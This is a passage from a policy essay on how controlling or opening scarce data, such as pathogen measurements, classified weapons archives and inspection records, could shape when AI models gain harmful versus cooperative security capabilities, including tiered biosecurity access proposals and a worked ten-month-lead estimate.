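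Nine of the programme's 33 challenges concern security. Five are mainly protective:

- detecting biological threats
- responding to nuclear emergencies
- tracing nuclear material to its source
- finding secret weapons programmes
- checking whether software is safe

Three others would speed up the design and production of American weapons, and the last concerns space. The project to find secret weapons programmes would combine intelligence, satellite images and environmental measurements, which few organisations outside government could do. One of the weapons projects aims to cut the design time for new components from years to months.

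The protective and military projects draw on much of the same knowledge. To work out what kind of bomb caused an explosion, investigators need to understand bomb design, and the Department of Energy cites its weapons history as a reason it can do this work. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes plans for AI to search results from classified weapons tests and old research still on paper and film. Once those records are readable, they can serve both purposes. The archive favours the state that owns it, but it doesn't favour defence over offence.

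Sharing government data and models more widely would help private defenders, but it would also create risks. According to MeriTalk, Darío Gil, who leads the programme, told Congress that his department will treat models like the data they were trained on, so private companies won't receive models trained on classified information. That should prevent leaks, but it also means that a power grid operator can't use a model trained on classified information about attacks on power grids. If the government shares more, thieves would have more targets. CSIS warns that they could steal valuable data from a company or university without breaking into a national laboratory, and recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

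The rules for cases in between remain unclear. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* notes that the president's order has no public rules for deciding when a model trained on secret data is itself secret. This matters a great deal to a water company that wants warnings from such a model but not the intelligence behind them.

### What happens to weaker states

Weaker states get some of the benefit for free. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects any ministry that installs it, in Kenya as well as in Washington. Mosk also found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, shifted their work away from the firms that had Mythos. Those who had worked only on these firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of the excluded firms got more human help.

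However, they don't get control. A country whose telephone network runs on an excluded company's equipment can't have Mythos search that equipment for flaws, but an American agency with access might. The NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A model that gives the United States a defensive lead could also make other countries easier to attack.

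Allies can lose access too. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after releasing them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the government later lifted export controls on Mythos 5, and that the company restored it for a set of American organisations. A foreign hospital that depended on the model would have had no say in these decisions. Even within the United States, AI companies help decide which security firms get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes.

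Scientific data may also become harder for weaker countries to get. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a "data winter" in which some research datasets have been restricted or have disappeared. If governments start treating data as a strategic asset, more of them may stop sharing it abroad. A country with few laboratories could then download a capable model but lack the data to use it on.

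A large lead in data can also make strong states less secure. Many countries protect their nuclear weapons by hiding them on submarines or mobile launchers. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and data analysis were making these weapons much easier to find and destroy. The satellite and sensor data that AI would need to verify a treaty could also help it track the launchers. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may build more of them or plan to fire them sooner. Either would put its stronger rival in greater danger.

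One argument for letting a few strong governments keep the lead anyway is that they can negotiate with and deter one another, whereas nobody can negotiate with every group that might download a dangerous dataset. This is more persuasive for pathogen data, where one careless or malicious user could harm millions, than for logs and patches, which mostly protect their users. It also depends on what those governments count as a threat, because an authoritarian government that combines tax records, phone locations and private messages may regard its own opposition as the attacker.

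Strong states could share their conclusions but keep the data. The Energy Department suggests this for its search for secret weapons programmes, and says that sharing "standardized, auditable insights" would strengthen cooperation. The recipients would still have to decide whether to believe the conclusions. In February 2003, the United States told the UN Security Council that its intelligence showed Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The claim was wrong, but most of the council's members had no comparable sources to check it against.

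## How the inputs could be controlled or opened, and how much time that buys

Owners of scarce data can lock it away, publish it, let approved people use it on supervised computers, or run a test on it and release only the scores. The most detailed proposals are for pathogen data, but several of these methods would also suit diplomatic archives and inspection records.

### Five levels of access to pathogen data

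Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
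| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review that classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would also cover privately funded research, which American biosafety policy often leaves to voluntary commitments.

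The United States had nothing like this by August 2026. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) found no federal framework even for judging the risks of biological training data. They recommend that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, extend the system it uses for human genetic data. Under that system, a committee approves access to the more sensitive records, and researchers can analyse the most sensitive ones only in the cloud.

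The NIH system also shows the drawbacks of such controls. Its committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want fixed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body.

For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure research environments, in which researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it. Reviewers check the results before the results leave the environment. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. A model trained on hazardous data could reveal some of it, so the model's parameters would have to stay inside too. Training large models there would require expensive computing clusters, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

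An approved user could still steal data, or a reviewer could miss something dangerous in the results. The operators could plant decoys in the data, such as a protein structure that could never fold, and hide marks in it to trace copies. These measures may reveal a theft, but the thief would still have the data.

### Funders, journals and secrecy law

Research funders can act faster than Congress because they can attach conditions to their grants. In the summer of 2026, the White House banned federal funding for seven kinds of pathogen research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

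This policy controls experiments rather than access to data, so it stops some measurements from being made. That is more secure than storing the measurements, but it also deprives vaccine designers of them. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half are related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Extending the controls to privately funded research would require a new law.

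Journals have less power. In 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice after a few months, and both journals published the work in full. A journal that refuses a paper can't stop its authors from posting it online. But many journals require authors to publish their data, and they could let them deposit it in a secure research environment instead.

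Secrecy law is the strongest form of control. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment someone creates it, but no equivalent rule covers biological data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some biological datasets. In January 2025 the department restricted exports of certain advanced laboratory instruments, partly to limit the datasets that rival countries could produce with them. Export controls hinder work with foreign researchers. Controls on data would also mainly affect what owners had kept private, because American rules generally exempt information already public.

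Even nuclear secrecy has limits. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design an atomic bomb, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, written from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper printed similar information.

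### Public copies and foreign laboratories

None of these measures can withdraw data that is already public. GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, is mostly open to anyone, and a developer can use such data to restore what a filter removed. Access rules can therefore protect only new datasets. Jassi Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous and untraceable.

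Foreign laboratories can also repeat an experiment whose results an American laboratory withholds. The *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a bill summary from the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, describes China as using open American data while closing its own to the rest of the world. American restrictions might reduce that imbalance, but they wouldn't stop China from generating the same measurements or publishing them.

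Scientists can also persuade owners to relax their restrictions. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of biological molecules, only through a website. After researchers protested, it released the code and let eligible academics request the model's parameters. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count this as a weakening of protection, but it was a large improvement for scientists who needed to run or adapt the model.

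### Scientists' objections and the replies

COVID-19 makes it hard to dismiss the objection that data controls could slow a pandemic response. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Measurements of how the virus binds to human cells would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4.

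Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for significant outbreaks, but it might have come too late in January 2020. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic rule could avoid this delay by opening the data as soon as a new virus spreads between people, so that the panel would meet only if it wanted to restrict the data again. The rule would also have to cover related viruses, since COVID-19 vaccine designers relied on earlier work on other coronaviruses.

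SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the wording of the new funding policy could make the rules less clear. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

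Bloomfield and colleagues also worry about vagueness, and want rules that name the viral families, types of data and amounts covered so that scientists don't have to guess. Such rules would be easier to follow but also easier to get around, for example by splitting a dataset into parts that each fall below the limit. Yassif calls it an open question whether managing data on human pathogens would be enough or controls would have to reach further.

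Some virologists doubt that the threat justifies the trouble of controlling the inputs. Many of those interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical about both the near-term benefits and the near-term risks of AI in their field. They expected their views to change as the technology matured, and models have since outscored specialists on written virology tests. Their scepticism is more persuasive about laboratory work, where evidence on current models is scarce.

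Restrictions could also favour rich institutions that already have security staff and government contacts. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that limited access to biological AI could become private gatekeeping, and argues for including public-health laboratories and scientists in regions prone to outbreaks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a standard credential and a fast route for accredited researchers. Their proposal would help a small American university more than a laboratory in a country whose government the United States distrusts.

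### Ways to open the inputs

**Faster declassification** would give developers more records of past negotiations. The president could cut the usual 25-year wait to 15 by executive order, which in 2026 would bring forward the release of records from 2002 to 2011. Reviewers would still have to protect living sources and information from foreign governments. Diplomats might also write less candidly if they expected publication during their careers. Accidental releases can't be undone, and they can slow later releases. In 1998, Congress worried that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets and ordered more careful checks, which slowed declassification.

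**Shared test sets** reveal much less. A foreign ministry could write 200 questions from its sealed files, run several companies' models on a secure computer and publish only the scores. Developers would learn whether their models were improving without seeing the files. With 200 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test would detect only large improvements. Developers who could run the test repeatedly might also tune their models to pass it without making them better at diplomacy. The US government has begun a similar effort in cybersecurity, where a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to develop classified tests for models that companies submit voluntarily.

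Secure access could let vetted researchers train models on records that are too sensitive to publish. The owner of the archive has to agree, and for records of a mediation that may mean both governments. Researchers would have to wait for clearance and submit their papers for review. The approach fails if the trained model has to stay inside the secure facility, because the skill then helps only the government that owns the records. In biology, companies are already giving vetted defenders access to models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

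**Public purchase of data** suits inputs that nobody has collected yet. *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025) proposes that the government pay nonprofit organisations to identify which data would be most useful and set quality standards for it. The NSCEB bill would instead mainly organise existing data. It would give the Energy Department $340 million over three years, and $80 million a year after that, to build a single entry point for biological data.

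If Congress passes the bill, the department would have two years to begin a pilot and five to open the full service. The bill requires regular independent checks of the platform's security, and the platform could also apply the five data levels to the riskiest datasets. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, similarly proposes using managed access to connect American biological data now scattered among separate owners.

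### An illustration of a ten-month lead

Suppose the harmful skill is designing a dangerous virus, and the cooperative skill is checking that laboratories comply with an agreement not to make one. The first depends on pathogen measurements, and the second on inspection records and readings from laboratory equipment. Without intervention, both skills would appear when the best model reached 180 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

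Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, if withholding the pathogen data raises the score needed for the harmful skill from 180 to 187, that skill arrives six months later. If opening the inspection data lowers the score needed for the cooperative skill from 180 to 175, that skill arrives about 4.3 months earlier. With both changes, the cooperative skill arrives about ten months before the harmful one.

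The 7 and the 5 are invented, since nobody has measured how many index points such datasets add. For scale, Epoch AI found when it launched the index that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, a model 7 points better could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Harmful skill delayed by | Cooperative skill advanced by | Lead |
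|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 6 months | 4.3 months | 10.3 months |
| Data leaks before the best model reaches 180 | 0 | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Data leaks three months after that | 3 months | 4.3 months | 7.3 months |
| Index rises 28 points a year | 3 months | 2.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Opened data helps both skills by 5 points | 1.7 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| General capability can't replace the withheld data | Until a leak or rediscovery | 4.3 months | Open-ended |

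The data has to stay secret from the day someone produces it, so a leak is more likely than the six-month delay might suggest. If the best models are two years away from 180, the data's owners have to protect it for two and a half years to gain those six months. Suppose five laboratories hold the data, and each has a 10% chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak within two years is about 65%, and if that happens, withholding the data gains nothing. If only one laboratory held the data, the chance would be 19%.

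Withholding data is most valuable when better reasoning never replaces it, as in the last row of the table, but few datasets are likely to fit that case completely. For example, in the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, larger models kept improving on viral mutations without viral training data, though much more slowly.

The cooperative half of the lead is less vulnerable to theft but more easily lost to delay, because the 5-point advantage exists only if the dataset is ready when the best model reaches 175. At 14 points a year, the index would rise 28 points before the NSCEB bill's deadline for starting the pilot and 70 points before its deadline for opening the full service.

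Restrictions can also delay legitimate work. If vaccine researchers have to wait three months for approval to use the withheld measurements, they lose half as much time as the restriction gains.

### The open-weight lag

Closed models already have a short lead over open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The overall gap may be somewhat larger than it looks, because Epoch AI has seen some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively.

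The six months gained by withholding data in the example is about twice the overall lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, and similar to their lag in cybersecurity. The two delays can add up. If inspectors use the best closed model and an attacker has to wait for an open-weight one, the inspectors' ten-month lead becomes about 13 months. But a government may refuse to send its inspection records to a foreign company and run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. The lead is then ten months if the attacker also relies on open-weight models, or about seven if the attacker gets past a closed model's safeguards.

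Specialised biological models give defenders no such lag, because developers typically release them with open weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. For these models, keeping the data scarce may provide most of the delay.

### What a treaty could do with ten months

Ten months is enough to bring a signed arms treaty into force, as the United States and Russia did with New START after signing it in April 2010. Inspections began about two months after it took effect. But the two governments had already spent about a year negotiating the treaty, and they could build on nearly two decades of experience with an earlier one.

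The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system. Governments negotiated over one from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A ten-month lead wouldn't be long enough to repeat those negotiations, and better software wouldn't settle the dispute over which laboratories foreign inspectors may enter.

A lead of this length is more useful to institutions that already have the authority to act. Companies that make DNA to order could update the software that screens for dangerous sequences. Health agencies could test new diagnostics, and two governments could each try out AI inspection at one laboratory. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that a pause before releasing a biological model should end when specific tasks like these are complete, and that 30 days is a poor measure of readiness. A vaccine takes longer. Britain authorised its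 first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited months more for a dose.

Governments that want to use such a lead for a treaty would have to do the slow work, such as negotiating the text, choosing the sites and training the inspectors, while the AI tools are still too weak to rely on. Once the tools worked, governments could use the ten months for ratification and the first visits. The lead would not have to last for the life of the treaty, because inspectors could keep using the tools after the harmful skill arrived.
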